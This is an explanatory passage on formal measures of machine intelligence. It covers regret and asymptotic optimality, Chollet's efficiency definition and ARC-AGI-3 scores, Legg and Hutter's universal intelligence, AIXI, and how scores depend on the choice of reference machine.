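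The Two Coins Game is easy to learn because the player sees the coins whatever the guess. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, the agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and sees only the payoff of the option it chose. It therefore has to spend some turns on options that may be worse. In 1985 the statisticians Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved a lower bound on the cost. It applies to any agent whose regret grows more slowly than every power of m, whatever the payoffs turn out to be. In the long run, such an agent's regret is at least about

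ln m × Σ Δ_i / D_i

The sum runs over the inferior options. Δ_i is how much lower option i's average reward is than the best option's, and D_i measures how easily option i's results can be distinguished from the best option's. For machines that pay either one dollar or nothing, D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)), where p is the inferior machine's chance of paying and q is the best machine's.

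Suppose one machine pays with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.5. Then Δ is 0.1, D is 0.0204, and the bound is 4.9 × ln m, or about $34 after 1,000 pulls and $68 after a million.

The logarithm comes from the number of pulls needed to rule out a mistake. If the second machine paid with probability 0.6, the chance that N pulls would give results typical of a 0.5 machine would be roughly e^(−0.0204N). Reducing this chance to one in a million takes about 677 pulls, each costing 10 cents on average. An agent that gave up on the machine much sooner would save a little in this case. But if the machine were in fact the better one, the agent would too often lose money on nearly all the remaining pulls.

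The bound describes the long run and can be meaningless before then. With chances of 0.51 and 0.50, the formula gives a loss of $345 after 1,000 pulls, although an agent that always chose the worse machine would lose only $10. The formula's figure stays above that agent's loss until about 55,000 pulls.

An agent has a harder task if its guarantee must hold for every possible gap between the machines. For k options and m pulls, Leike gives a worst-case regret bound proportional to √(km). A large gap is easy to detect and a tiny one adds little regret per mistake, so the hardest gap lies in between and shrinks as m grows. Multiplying the number of pulls by 100 multiplies this bound by 10, so the bound on regret per pull falls to a tenth of its earlier value.

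### Sample complexity and asymptotic optimality

Regret adds up the sizes of an agent's mistakes, while sample complexity counts how often it makes large ones. An agent has sample complexity C(ε, δ) if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it falls short of the best possible value by more than ε on at most C cycles. If we consider only the current cycle's reward and set ε to 0.05, the exploring agent falls short by more than ε on 80 cycles and the steady agent does so on every cycle. If we raise ε to 0.2, the steady agent never falls short by more than ε. An evaluator who tolerates small errors may therefore prefer an agent whose regret grows without limit.

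Researchers have proved such bounds for Markov decision processes, environments in which the next observation and reward depend only on the latest observation and action. Leike reports one that is proportional, apart from logarithmic factors, to

T × log(1/δ) / (ε² (1 − γ)³)

where T is the number of possible transitions between states and γ is the discount factor. Halving ε makes the bound four times as large. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99, so that the agent looks about 100 steps ahead instead of 10, makes it a thousand times as large.

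In more general environments, researchers often show only that an agent does well eventually. The agent's shortfall at each step is the value of switching to the best policy from that point minus the value of continuing with its own policy. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if this shortfall tends to zero with probability 1 in every environment of the class, and weakly asymptotically optimal if the shortfall's average over time does. Asymptotic optimality in mean requires the expected shortfall to tend to zero.

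An agent repeatedly chooses between two machines, one that always pays a dollar and one that never pays. It chooses the bad machine at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the good machine at every other step. It makes only 20 mistakes in the first million steps, so its regret grows logarithmically and its average regret per step tends to zero. But with a fixed discount factor it is not strongly asymptotically optimal, because at each of these endlessly recurring mistakes its expected discounted reward falls short of the optimum by at least a fixed amount.

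An agent may have to make occasional mistakes like these to learn. In a simplified version of one of Leike's examples, an agent earns a reward of 0.5 a step by staying at home. A ten-step corridor leads to a door that may unlock at any time, and behind the door the agent would earn 1 a step. An agent that stops checking the door will miss the higher reward if the door unlocks later, so it has to keep making the trip. It performs poorly on each trip to a locked door, but it can still be weakly optimal if the trips become rare enough that the share of time they take falls to zero.

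Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter proved in 2011 that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Agents that choose partly at random can do better:

| Agent | How it acts | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal agent, such as AIXI | Maximises expected reward under its updated probabilities | No asymptotic optimality in all computable environments |
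| BayesExp | Does the same, but explores for a whole horizon when it expects to learn enough | Weak, if its horizon grows more slowly than time |
| Thompson sampling | Draws a candidate environment at random from its updated probabilities, follows the best policy for it for one horizon, then draws again | In mean, but not strong |
| Inq | Explores at random, and more often when it expects to learn more | Strong, if its horizon is bounded |

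Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Hutter published the result for Inq in 2019. All these guarantees assume that the true environment is among the agent's candidates. AIXI fails because it can stop exploring too early. Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that with some priors it may not explore at all.

None of these guarantees covers how fast an agent learns. An agent that wastes its first billion steps and then acts perfectly is strongly asymptotically optimal. Leike would prefer guarantees for finite times, but these are impossible in general environments without further assumptions.

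### Traps

Regret guarantees fail when an agent can make a mistake it cannot undo. In an example that Leike takes from Hutter, the agent's first action leads either to "heaven", where the reward is 1 forever, or to "hell", where it is 0 forever. In one environment, action α leads to heaven and β to hell, and in the other they are swapped. The agent cannot tell which environment it is in.

Suppose the agent chooses α with probability q. Over m steps, its expected regret is (1 − q)m in the first environment and qm in the second. These add up to m, so at least one is m/2 or more, and no learner can guarantee sublinear regret in both. Learning faster doesn't help, because the agent knows which environment it is in after one step but can no longer use that knowledge.

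Sample complexity and asymptotic optimality have the opposite problem. Both compare the agent with the best policy from its present position, and in hell every policy earns 0. An agent that falls into hell has therefore made one mistake, and it counts as optimal from then on.

These definitions can even favour reckless agents. Suppose a door hides either treasure or permanent ruin, and an agent can find out which only by opening it. An agent that never opens the door is not asymptotically optimal, because it misses the treasure in the environment that has one, whereas an agent that opens it is asymptotically optimal in both environments. Leike concludes that in such classes of environments an agent either falls into a trap or is not asymptotically optimal.

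An evaluator who assigns weights to the environments can still compare agents. If the environment where α leads to heaven gets 90% of the weight, choosing α has an expected reward of 0.9 a step and choosing β has 0.1. The ranking then depends on the weights, a dependence that regret guarantees were meant to avoid.

The guarantees hold again if the agent can recover from its mistakes. Leike's recoverability condition compares an agent that has always followed the best policy with one that behaves as badly as possible up to step t and then switches to that policy. The difference between their expected future values must tend to zero as t grows. For example, suppose an agent that has chosen badly is never more than ten unrewarded steps from the best machine. If it looks 20 steps ahead, it loses up to half the available reward while getting back, but if it looks 1,000 steps ahead, it loses at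 most 1 per cent. The condition therefore holds if the agent's horizon keeps growing, but it fails with a fixed discount factor of 0.95, even though the agent can always get back.

Leike proves that an agent has sublinear regret if it is asymptotically optimal in mean, the environment is recoverable, the discount weights are positive and decreasing, and the discount horizon grows more slowly than time. If the horizon grew in proportion to time, the agent might keep spending a fixed share of its time exploring. Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, so it has sublinear regret under the same conditions on the environment and discounting.

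For Markov decision processes, the regret bounds include the time needed to recover, measured by the diameter d. This is the largest average number of steps needed to get from one state to another by the quickest route. With S states and A actions, the worst-case regret over m steps is at least proportional to √(SAdm). For 20 states, 4 actions and a diameter of 10, this bound is about 28,000 over a million steps, ignoring a constant factor. A trap with no way out makes the diameter infinite, so bounds of this kind no longer guarantee anything.

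### Chollet's definition

An agent that starts with the right policy has no regret and makes no mistakes, so these measures don't show whether it worked out the policy itself or its designers supplied it. François Chollet, an AI researcher, addressed this problem in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), arguing that developers can "buy" skill for a system with built-in knowledge or enough training data, which hides how well the system can handle anything new. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill over a range of tasks, given the system's priors and experience. Here "priors" means everything useful that the system starts with, not just probabilities.

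For one task and one course of training, his formula is in essence

score = skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

and the overall score is a weighted average over tasks and courses of training. Each term in the fraction is relative to the Kolmogorov complexity of the shortest program that solves the task to the required standard. Priors are the share of that program's information that the initial system already contains. Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives in training, divided by the same total. Generalisation difficulty is the share that remains unexplained given the initial system and the shortest program that does best on the training examples.

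Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shortest solution takes 1,000 bits. A learner starts with 200 of them and gets the other 800 from training. Given the initial system and the shortest program for the training examples, 300 bits of the solution remain unexplained. If skill counts as 1, the score is 0.3 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.3. A forgetful learner that has to relearn 500 of the bits scores 0.3 / (0.2 + 1.3) = 0.2. A system with the whole solution built in leaves nothing unexplained, so its generalisation difficulty and its score are 0, however well it performs. The score is also 0 if training is so thorough that the shortest program for the training examples is already the solution.

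The formula has several weaknesses. It uses Kolmogorov complexity, which nobody can calculate in general and which depends on the reference machine. The evaluator must also choose the tasks, their weights and the required standard of skill. The fraction has no upper limit as priors and experience approach zero, so a lucky blind guess could get an extremely high score.

Like the simplicity-weighted version of Kosoy's measure, the formula ignores computing time. It counts perfect chess play as prior knowledge for any program that contains the rules and an exhaustive search, even if the program would need longer than the age of the universe to find one move. Chollet acknowledged that time, energy and computing could matter, but left them out.

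"Experience" is also hard to compare between people and machines. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, requires the terms of a definition to mean the same thing for both, and gives "memory" as an example of a term that doesn't. One could count a person's experience from birth or from the start of the test, and a language model's from the start of its training or from its first move. The choice can change which of them counts as the more efficient learner. Chen compares learning efficiency with five other definitions and prefers one based on predicting the future and benefiting from the predictions.

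### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet also designed a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles use different rules and require only basic concepts, such as objects and counting. The test is thus meant to give all solvers similar priors instead of measuring each solver's priors.

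ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games that have no instructions or stated goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the aim as testing whether a system can explore, build a model of the game, work out a goal and plan. An agent's score depends on how many actions it takes on each level compared with people playing for the first time. It gets 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

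*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score rose from 0.51% in March to 7.78% in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with a "provider adapter" that preserved its reasoning between requests. The second set of figures below, from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), shows the newest models' scores in December.

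| Model | Standard software | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | Not reported |

The gap between the columns shows how much the surrounding software affects scores. The standard software carries forward only the notes a model saves, so the model may have to work out parts of the game again. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, after engineers retained its reasoning and let it condense long histories. Zeng and colleagues scored about 99% on the public games by having Claude models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened and plan with it. However, they reran low-scoring games with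 a stronger model and kept the better result, which a first-time human player cannot do.

ARC-AGI-2 is also close to solved. Faisal reports that the winning score in ARC Prize's annual competition, where systems run offline, rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. In the games, it tries short series of actions and records confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses in files. It learns each game through these notes, without training on the test games. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

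On 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tested. By this measure, it learns new games more efficiently than people do. But the count starts at the first move and leaves out everything the model learned in training, which Chollet's formula would include as priors. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task, which does not measure prior knowledge either.

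Systems trained from scratch give some idea of how much earlier training contributes. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes a small model that learned only from about a thousand ARC puzzles, with the test answers hidden. It solved 44% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 7% of those in ARC-AGI-2. A larger model trained from scratch, with 76 million parameters, has since scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Vakde argues that ARC-AGI-1 remains a useful test of how much a system can learn from little data, if one excludes large language models and systems that rely on extensive synthetic data or on human knowledge built into their design.

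## Universal intelligence across all computable environments

ARC Prize chooses the games in its tests, and an evaluator who measures expected utility achieved chooses the environments and their weights. Legg and Hutter wanted to minimize such choices, so they included every environment a computer could simulate and weighted them by a single rule based on simplicity.

### Which environments count

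Legg and Hutter include only environments for which a program can calculate the probabilities of what the environment returns. Without this restriction, there would be uncountably many environments, and some would have no finite description, so no computer could run them as tests. Most would also have too little structure for an agent to learn from.

An environment's probabilities must be computable, but its outcomes can be random. No program can predict the tosses of a fair coin, but a very short one can output the probability of heads, 1/2, so the Two Coins Game qualifies. The class also includes environments that change over time or contain other computable agents.

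Some critics think the universe itself may not be computable, for instance because they believe in free will. Legg and Hutter reply that no law of standard physics is incomputable. Quantum computers may be faster than ordinary ones, but an ordinary computer could eventually compute anything they can. If someone did discover an incomputable process, the definition could be rebuilt on a broader model of computation. Even without this change, computable approximations would remain extremely accurate in a huge range of situations. Genewein and colleagues call the assumption that the universe is computable widely accepted but not undisputed, and cite Roger Penrose's proposal that explaining consciousness may need new and possibly incomputable physics.

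The second condition limits an environment's total reward to 1, which also replaces the discount factor. Without a limit, one environment with a total reward of a million could outweigh thousands of others. Critics object that nothing requires the universe to satisfy such a limit. Legg and Hutter answer that the limit applies only to the goal system, which interprets the universe's states as rewards and could meet the limit by discounting.

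Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, points out that the class of environments contains every possible timetable of rewards, so the score does not depend on a single preference between early and late reward. However, the weights make timetables that are simple to describe count for more.

### Why simplicity sets the weights

A uniform average over infinitely many environments is impossible, because equal positive weights would add up to infinity and zero weights would give every agent a score of zero. Any workable set of weights must have a finite total. If that total is 1, fewer than 1,000 environments can have a weight above 0.001, and fewer than a million can have one above 0.000001. However small the threshold, only finitely many environments can have a weight above it, so all environments whose shortest programs exceed some length must have weights at or below it. Some preference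 for simplicity is therefore unavoidable, but this argument doesn't determine how strong it should be.

Uniform weights would be little use even where they are possible. If all eight sequences of three bits are equally likely, every method of predicting the next bit gets 1.5 bits right on average. The "No Free Lunch" theorem of David Wolpert and William Macready extends this result to search methods, and Bruce Edmonds cited it as proof that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem assumes uniform weights, which their measure does not use.

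Legg and Hutter's positive reason for favouring simplicity is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. An IQ test may ask for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and then gives 58. A person who answers 10 is using Occam's razor, perhaps without noticing. Legg and Hutter regard this as part of intelligence, so they give simple environments more weight, which makes agents that use the razor correctly score better on average.

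This step makes the evaluator's weights match the prior that, in their view, a rational agent should have. Someone could accept Occam's razor as a guide to belief and still think a score should give more weight to complex environments, for example because those environments matter more to people.

### Kolmogorov complexity

Legg and Hutter measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. The program runs on a chosen universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion 0s has low complexity because a short program can print it. Legg gives a 28-character C program that prints 1s forever, and estimates that a program for the digits of π would be at least ten times as long.

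Most strings cannot be produced by a program much shorter than the string itself. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that are more than 10 bits shorter than these strings. So fewer than one string in 1,024 can be compressed by more than 10 bits.

The complexity of an environment μ, written K(μ), is the length of the shortest program that describes its probabilities. Legg makes this exact by numbering the environments and defining K(μ) as the length of the shortest program that outputs μ's number. The size of the number would be a poor measure, since 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is enormous but easy to describe, while a much smaller number made of 100 random bits takes about 100 bits to specify.

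No algorithm can compute K for every object. One could run all short programs side by side and note the shortest that has produced the object so far, which gives an upper limit on K. But a shorter program that is still running might produce the object later, and no general method can determine whether it will ever stop.

The weight of an environment is 2 to the power −K(μ), so each extra bit of complexity halves it. This is the probability of producing the environment's shortest program by flipping a fair coin for each bit. A given 3-bit program has probability 1/8, and a given 4-bit program 1/16.

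For the weights to have a finite total, no valid program may be the beginning of another. If every string of bits were a valid program, the two 1-bit programs would have a total weight of 1, as would the four 2-bit programs and the programs of every other length, so the overall total would be infinite. The programs 0, 10, 110 and 111 follow the rule. Their weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to 1, the highest total the rule allows.

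### The formula

Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence of an agent with policy π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Υ is the Greek letter upsilon. The sum runs over every computable environment μ whose total reward cannot exceed 1. This set formalizes the "wide range of environments" in their informal definition. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ and represents its ability to achieve goals. The goal is part of the environment. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight, in line with Occam's razor.

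The formula is a special case of expected utility achieved, in which utility is total reward and each environment's complexity determines its weight, except that the weights may add up to less than 1.

Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits. A generalist agent does fairly well in the two simpler ones, while a specialist performs perfectly in the most complex one and earns nothing in the other two.

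| Complexity | Weight | Generalist's value | Contribution | Specialist's value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12500 | 0.6 | 0.07500 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.03125 | 0.5 | 0.01563 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.00098 | 0.1 | 0.00010 | 1 | 0.00098 |
| Total | | | 0.091 | | 0.001 |

The generalist scores about 93 times as much as the specialist. An agent that earned 0.008 in the simplest environment and nothing in the others would tie with the specialist.

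The ratio between two scores depends on which environments the class includes, so the ratio of 93 does not mean that the generalist is 93 times as intelligent. Suppose the class also contains an environment of complexity 4 that gives the full reward whatever the agent does. It adds 0.0625 to every agent's score, so the totals become 0.153 and 0.063 and the ratio falls to 2.4. The order of the scores and the difference between them stay the same.

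### Ranking simple agents

Since nobody can calculate these sums, Legg and Hutter rank five agents by informal argument. The first chooses its actions at random. It scores above zero because some environments reward any action, but it cannot exploit even the simplest pattern. The second is Deep Blue, whose skill adds little to its score because chess has a small weight.

The third agent is a simple learner that keeps a table of how much reward has followed each action after each observation. Ninety per cent of the time it takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it takes a random action. Legg and Hutter argue that almost every environment has some structure that such an agent can use, so it ranks above the random agent and Deep Blue.

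Two example environments show what the table learner misses. In the alternating environment, the agent can go up or down, and in cycle k it receives a reward of 2⁻ᵏ if its action differs from its previous one. In the slide environment, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest, for a reward of 2⁻ᵏ⁻⁴, or climb, for no reward. From the top, it slides down in the next cycle whatever it does, and receives 2⁻ᵏ for that cycle.

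The fourth agent's table covers the last two actions, observations and rewards, so it can learn that alternating is worthwhile. The fifth has the same memory but chooses actions by the estimated reward over the next two cycles instead of one. If it is at the bottom in cycle 1, resting twice would earn 1/32 + 1/64, or about 0.05, while climbing and then sliding would earn 0.25. An agent that looked only one cycle ahead would compare 1/32 for resting with 0 for climbing, and would rest.

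From the table learner to the planner, each agent can exploit patterns that the previous one cannot, and Legg and Hutter conclude that its universal intelligence is higher. This is plausible, but the ordering does not hold in every environment. The expected totals below assume that no reward is possible in the first cycle of the alternating environment, that the table learner initially has no preference there, and that it treats resting as the better action on the slide.

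| Agent | Alternating | Slide |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Random agent | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Table learner | 0.18 | 0.08 |

In both environments the table learner does worse than the random agent, because it settles on one action and rarely leaves it. It can rank higher overall only because of its results in other environments. A longer memory slows learning, because it spreads the same experience over more table entries. This matters when rewards shrink quickly, as in the alternating environment, where less than 0.001 of reward remains after the tenth cycle. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that it is usually difficult to prove which of two more complex agents scores higher.

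Less intuitively, Legg notes that an agent that can learn only to predict the sequences 0000… and 1111… outranks Deep Blue, because these sequences have very short programs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the program for one of these sequences is 20 bits long and the program for chess is 1,000. An agent that earns 0.5 on the sequence adds about 0.0000005 to its score, while perfect chess adds less than 10⁻³⁰⁰. Legg concluded in 2008 that, by this measure, AI had gone backwards by turning from simple general systems to specialised ones. The leading systems have since become much more general. Genewein and colleagues describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count as human-level general intelligence.

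People are hard to place on the scale. They would find the patterns in very simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for the information that human senses provide. Legg and Hutter suggest that some learning algorithms might not score much lower than people, and say that the only way to find out is by experiment.

### Complex environments can be easy

Complex environments count for less, which may seem odd because many people think of intelligence as the ability to deal with complexity. But a complex environment is not necessarily difficult. Legg and Hutter imagine an environment with intricate relationships between actions and observations, in which the reward is always the maximum. An agent would struggle to predict its next observation but would always earn the full reward. They suggest that a problem is difficult when even the simplest good solution is complex.

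An environment's weight depends on its complexity because Occam's razor concerns which hypothesis is true, not how useful a hypothesis is for earning reward. Two environments that always give the maximum reward are equally easy, but the simpler one is more probable in advance.

*Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) criticises this use of the universal distribution in place of a measure of difficulty, because it gives the simplest problems a very high weight. Legg grants that weighting by the simplest good solution may have some merit, and that it can work well for algorithms that combine the advice of several experts. This weighting would not rate chess as difficult, though, because a short program can play it perfectly by exhaustive search.

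### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000, before he and Legg proposed their measure. AIXI assigns each computable environment μ a prior probability of 2^(−K(μ)), updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule and plans for the highest expected reward.

Legg and Hutter (2006) note in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* that an agent's universal intelligence equals its expected total reward in a single mixed environment, where each computable environment's weight is its probability. AIXI maximizes this expected reward and therefore has the highest possible score, provided that it uses the measure's limit on total reward instead of a discount factor. Hibbard adds that AIXI and the measure must share a reference machine, since another machine could assign different complexities to the environments.

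Suppose two environments each have a left and a right button. Only the left button gives a reward in environment A, which has complexity 3, and only the right button does in B, which has complexity 5. The correct button gives a reward of 1/2 in the first cycle, 1/4 in the second, and so on. The weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so A is initially four times as probable as B.

| Policy | Value in A | Value in B | Score |
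|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Always right | 0 | 1 | 0.031 |
| Right first, then whichever pays | 0.5 | 1 | 0.094 |
| Left first, then whichever pays (AIXI) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.141 |

AIXI has the highest score, although "always right" earns twice as much in B. AIXI is optimal in that no agent has a higher weighted total, but other agents can beat it in particular environments.

Legg also reports that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This property does not distinguish AIXI from other agents, since Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

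A stronger theorem concerns a Bayesian agent of the same kind whose prior covers only a chosen class of environments. If any agent can learn to perform optimally throughout that class, this agent will too. Such classes include bandit problems and Markov decision processes in which the agent can always return to any state. The theorem does not cover the class of all computable environments, because some contain traps. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts that researchers once conjectured that AIXI would still be strongly asymptotically optimal in that class, but the results on bad priors refuted the conjecture.

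Even AIXI may learn slowly when it lacks information. Legg describes an environment with N buttons, only one of which gives a reward. Specifying the correct button takes about log₂ N bits, so 1,024 buttons add only about 10 bits of complexity. But if all the buttons are equally likely to be correct, any agent, however good, has to try them one at a time, and it will press about 512 wrong ones on average. Each extra bit doubles this number.

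Legg and Hutter derived their measure from an ordering of agents that Hutter had defined to match AIXI's equations, so AIXI's place at the top does not confirm that the measure captures intelligence. Their evidence for that is their argument from informal definitions of intelligence and the measure's sensible ranking of simple agents.

### Compared with utility achieved in one environment

An average over environments can distinguish good decisions from luck. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and points to each in turn, asking "Yes or No?" The player gets the note for answering yes and loses it for answering no. Any sensible player is answering yes by the 13th note, but the questioner has secretly decided to shoot anyone who does so in that round, while a less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might answer no and survive.

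The dim player may well achieve more in this one environment. But the universal measure also includes the same game without the gun, which has more weight because it is simpler. If the gun and the number 13 take 10 extra bits to describe, the game without them has 1,024 times the weight.

The measure also removes the need to choose tasks by hand, so neither a company nor a critic can change a system's score by selecting the games it plays best or worst. One scale covers everything from a random agent to AIXI. The evaluator must still choose the reference machine, and that choice can change the ranking.

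The evaluator cannot calculate the score, however, because K is incomputable and the sum has infinitely many terms. Practical tests can only approximate the measure, which *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

The measure also loses relevance to any particular world. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the rest. This is roughly right, but complex environments are so numerous that their total weight is not negligible. Suppose each program consists of some data preceded by a header that states the number of data bits, and that the header for 1,000 bits takes 19 bits. Each program with 1,000 bits of data then has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰¹⁹, but there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, so their total weight is 2⁻¹⁹, or about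 one in 500,000. With a standard code for the headers, programs with at least 128 bits of data have 0.8 per cent of the total weight. An ability can therefore make a visible difference to the score if it helps in a vast number of complex environments, but not if it helps in just one.

The world people live in is one environment, and probably a complex one, so it carries little weight in the average. An agent could cure diseases and run factories here and barely raise its universal intelligence score, unless the same abilities helped it in other environments. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that an average over all computable worlds is the wrong measure for systems meant to be useful in this one. They suggest that one could restrict the tasks to those of current or future human interest, or give such tasks more weight. A strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees,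 and either change would again require someone to judge which tasks matter.

*Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) offers a more systematic adjustment, which is to measure an environment's complexity given a body of knowledge about the world. The program that describes the environment can use this knowledge without it counting toward the program's length. If an environment takes 1,000 bits to describe from scratch but only 30 bits given an encyclopedia, its weight rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻³⁰. The evaluator must choose which body of knowledge to use.

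When a goal is awkward to express as rewards, AIXI can instead maximise a utility function of the kind Wyeth and Hutter use, and the environment then needs to return only observations. To ensure that a best policy exists, they require the utility function to be continuous, meaning roughly that events in the very distant future can change utility only slightly. Suppose an agent earns a utility of 1 − 1/n for stopping at step n and 0 for never stopping. Stopping one step later is always better, but never stopping is the worst option, so no policy is best.

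### AIXI as an upper limit on superintelligence

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues use AIXI as the endpoint of their scale of machine intelligence. On this scale, artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly matches the median human on most cognitive tasks, while artificial superintelligence (ASI) would outperform large groups of human experts in virtually every field. Their example of such a group is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010.

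ASI may be very different from current systems, so in addition to extrapolating from them, Genewein and colleagues ask what limits no system could exceed. No agent can have a higher universal intelligence than AIXI, and on average over all computable environments, no predictor learns from data more efficiently than the one AIXI uses. Some programs that approximate AIXI are guaranteed to improve with more computing power, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it for steady gains, so they are of little practical use.

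AIXI is a learning algorithm that starts with no data, while a trained language model has already learned from a vast amount of text, so comparing the two directly is unfair. Genewein and colleagues say that one should compare AIXI with the model's architecture and training method, or compare the trained model with an AIXI that has received the same data. Even then, a more specialised system may do better on a particular set of benchmarks, because AIXI's advantage is guaranteed only as the set of tasks becomes broad enough.

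The upper limit therefore applies to a weighted total, not to each ability separately, so we can't infer from it whether an ASI could cure a particular disease or build a fusion reactor. Genewein and colleagues use chess to make a similar point about theoretical limits in general. Provably perfect play may be out of reach for any physical computer, but programs already play extremely well without it.

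## How the score depends on the weights given to environments

In the example of the generalist and the specialist, the three environments had complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits, and the generalist scored 0.091 to the specialist's 0.001. Those complexities were measured on one reference machine. On another universal machine, the shortest program for the specialist's environment might be 3 bits long, and the shortest for each of the others 10 bits.

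| Environment | Old weight | New weight | Generalist's value | Specialist's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.12500 | 0.00098 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Second | 0.03125 | 0.00098 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Third | 0.00098 | 0.12500 | 0.1 | 1 |

The specialist now scores 0.125 and the generalist about 0.014. The order has reversed, although both agents behave exactly as before.

Legg and Hutter wrote in 2006 that one can "simply pick one universal Turing machine" and keep to it, because the choice changes complexity only by an additive constant, a result called the invariance theorem. Any universal machine can run another machine's programs if it first reads a translator that makes it imitate the other machine. If the translator is c bits long, any object's complexity is at most c bits higher on the first machine than on the second.

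Each extra bit halves a weight, so even a constant of a few bits can change the weights greatly. If there are c-bit translators in both directions, every weight, and therefore every score, stays within a factor of 2ᶜ of its old value. But one agent's score can fall while another's rises, so the theorem guarantees their order only if the higher score was more than 2²ᶜ times the lower. For the 7-bit changes in the table, the generalist would have needed more than 16,384 times the specialist's score for this guarantee, but it had only 93 times. For 100-bit translators, the required ratio is about 10⁶⁰.

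### Machines with a favourite

It is easy to build a universal machine that favours one object. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, starts with a natural machine and a string of a million random bits, which almost certainly has no short program. He defines a second machine that prints this string when it reads the program 0. If a program begins with 1, the second machine runs the rest as the natural machine would. The second machine is still universal, and every other program is only one bit longer, but the random string now has a complexity of 1.

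Hibbard's *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008) applied a similar construction to universal intelligence. On his machine, the program 1 describes a favoured environment. Programs that begin with one to nine 0s and then a 1 never finish. If a program begins with ten 0s, the rest of it runs on an ordinary machine. The favoured environment therefore has a weight of 1/2, while all the others together have at most 1/1,024. An agent's score is half its value in the favoured environment, to within a thousandth. If that environment is a game of chess, Deep Blue scores higher than almost any agent that has to learn the rules.

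Adding more 0s makes the remaining weight as small as one likes. Hibbard also points out that on every machine, a finite number of environments determines all but a tiny part of the score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* raises an instance of this when it objects that environments of complexity up to about 100 determine almost all of the score. Which environments these are depends on the reference machine.

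### The dogmatic prior

AIXI's prior also depends on a reference machine, so a bad choice of machine can make the agent perform poorly as well as distort the measure. Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 how severe these effects can be. They allow any prior that gives every computable environment some positive weight. One can make such a prior by shrinking all the ordinary weights by the same factor and giving the freed weight to any environment one chooses.

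The dogmatic prior can be built from any computable policy, such as always pressing the left button. The added environment behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture of all environments as long as the agent presses left. Once the agent presses anything else, this environment gives a reward of 0 forever, which is the "hell" of the earlier examples. The prior gives this environment 99% of the weight and the ordinary mixture the remaining 1%.

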